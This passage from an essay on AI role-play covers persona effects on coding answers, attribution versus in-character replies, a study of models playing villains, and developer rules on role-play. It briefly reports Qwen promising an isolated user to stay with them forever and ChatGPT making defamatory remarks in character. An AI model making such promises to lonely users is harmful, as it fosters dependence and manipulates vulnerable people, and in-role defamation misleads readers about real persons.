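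A model can also take on an identity without being told to. In *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get*, Gupta, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-OSS-120B to solve programming problems, introducing the user with wording such as "You are assisting a developer with this background", followed by a nationality, gender and level of experience. These details were irrelevant to the problems, but up to 65% of replies contained traces of them, such as a greeting from the user's culture.

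The effect on the code was small and inconsistent. Compared with a prompt without a background, the 18 backgrounds lowered Gemini's correctness by an average of 1.54 percentage points, but every one of them raised GPT-OSS's. Since every background helped GPT-OSS, the improvement seems more likely to come from adding a description than from a stereotype about any one group.

Greeting someone in their own language is also very different from losing one's own voice, and describing the user is different from describing a third party. The study is still a reason not to assume that the assistant's behavior stays the same whenever the prompt doesn't ask it to adopt a persona. Kunkel and colleagues similarly found that the statement "I am a CFO" changed models' answers about the environment.

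### What attribution does for the reader

No study discussed here tested whether readers can tell attributed views from endorsed ones, so this part of the argument depends on how the two kinds of reply are worded. A prediction such as "The leader would say that outsiders are corrupt" states whose view it is. When the model answers in role with "Outsiders are corrupt", only the prompt shows that the reply is a performance, and readers no longer see the prompt once someone copies the reply into a post.

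ChatGPT attacked the European Union while playing Steve Jobs, and Deshpande and colleagues warn that such replies could defame the person portrayed. A reader who saw only the reply might think Jobs had said it. Rewording it as a prediction, such as "Jobs would call the EU a relic", would prevent that mistake, but the prediction would be a sincere claim about him, and it could be false.

Attribution also doesn't prevent harm that comes from the content itself. Working instructions for a weapon are just as dangerous in a sentence that begins "A terrorist would". An insult to a religion can still hurt its members when the model attributes it to a bigot, and a reader may enjoy or repeat it.

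Description helps more when the harm depends on who seems to be speaking. In a simulated conversation in *The Assistant Axis*, Qwen promised an increasingly isolated user that it would be with them forever. "A devoted companion might promise to stay forever" would affect a lonely person much less, because nobody is making the promise. The case for description is therefore strongest for companionship, flattery and persuasion, and weakest for dangerous information.

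### The cost of refusing unpleasant roles

A blanket preference for description over role-play would interfere with many legitimate uses. A nurse can't practise calming an abusive patient by reading a summary of what such a patient would say. A novelist needs dialogue for a villain, and a survey simulation that leaves out prejudiced respondents will make the public look less prejudiced than it is.

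Models already play unpleasant characters less well than good ones. In *Too Good to be Bad*, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had leading models play 800 fictional characters, 200 at each of four moral levels. Another model deducted points for behaviour that didn't fit the character. The average score was 3.21 for moral paragons, 3.14 for good people with flaws, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. In a scene between two scheming rulers, Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a shouting match instead of a battle of wits.

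Yi and colleagues blame safety training for models' poor performance as villains, and Claude models did rank low in these roles despite high general ratings. But the study did not compare models before and after that training. The biggest drop in performance was between flawed heroes and egoists, and playing a selfish character is rarely dangerous. Training a model to be helpful and honest may explain that drop better than rules against harm, and schemers may simply be harder to write.

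The wording of the role made almost no difference, with scores for "You are the character of" and "You are playing the role of" within 0.06 of each other at every moral level. The researchers call the second version third-person, but both tell the model to perform. Reminding a model that it is an actor therefore barely changed how well it played villains, and the study did not measure whether the reminder made the replies safer.

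### Developers' limits on role-play

Developers mostly allow role-play and restrict what a model may do in character. In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic compares the model to an actor who plays many parts while keeping the same values. Businesses can give Claude another name and personality, but Claude must not deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks. Anthropic also wants Claude to break character when staying in it would cause harm, including to the user's wellbeing. The constitution exempts performed speech from its honesty rules, but these limits still apply.

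OpenAI's Model Spec likewise permits fiction and role-play within limits on harmful content. In December 2025, the company added stricter rules for teenagers, under which its models should avoid immersive romantic role-play and first-person sexual or violent role-play, even when it isn't graphic. A model can still discuss romance or violence with a teenager outside role-play, so OpenAI does treat playing a character as riskier than discussing one when the user is a teenager.
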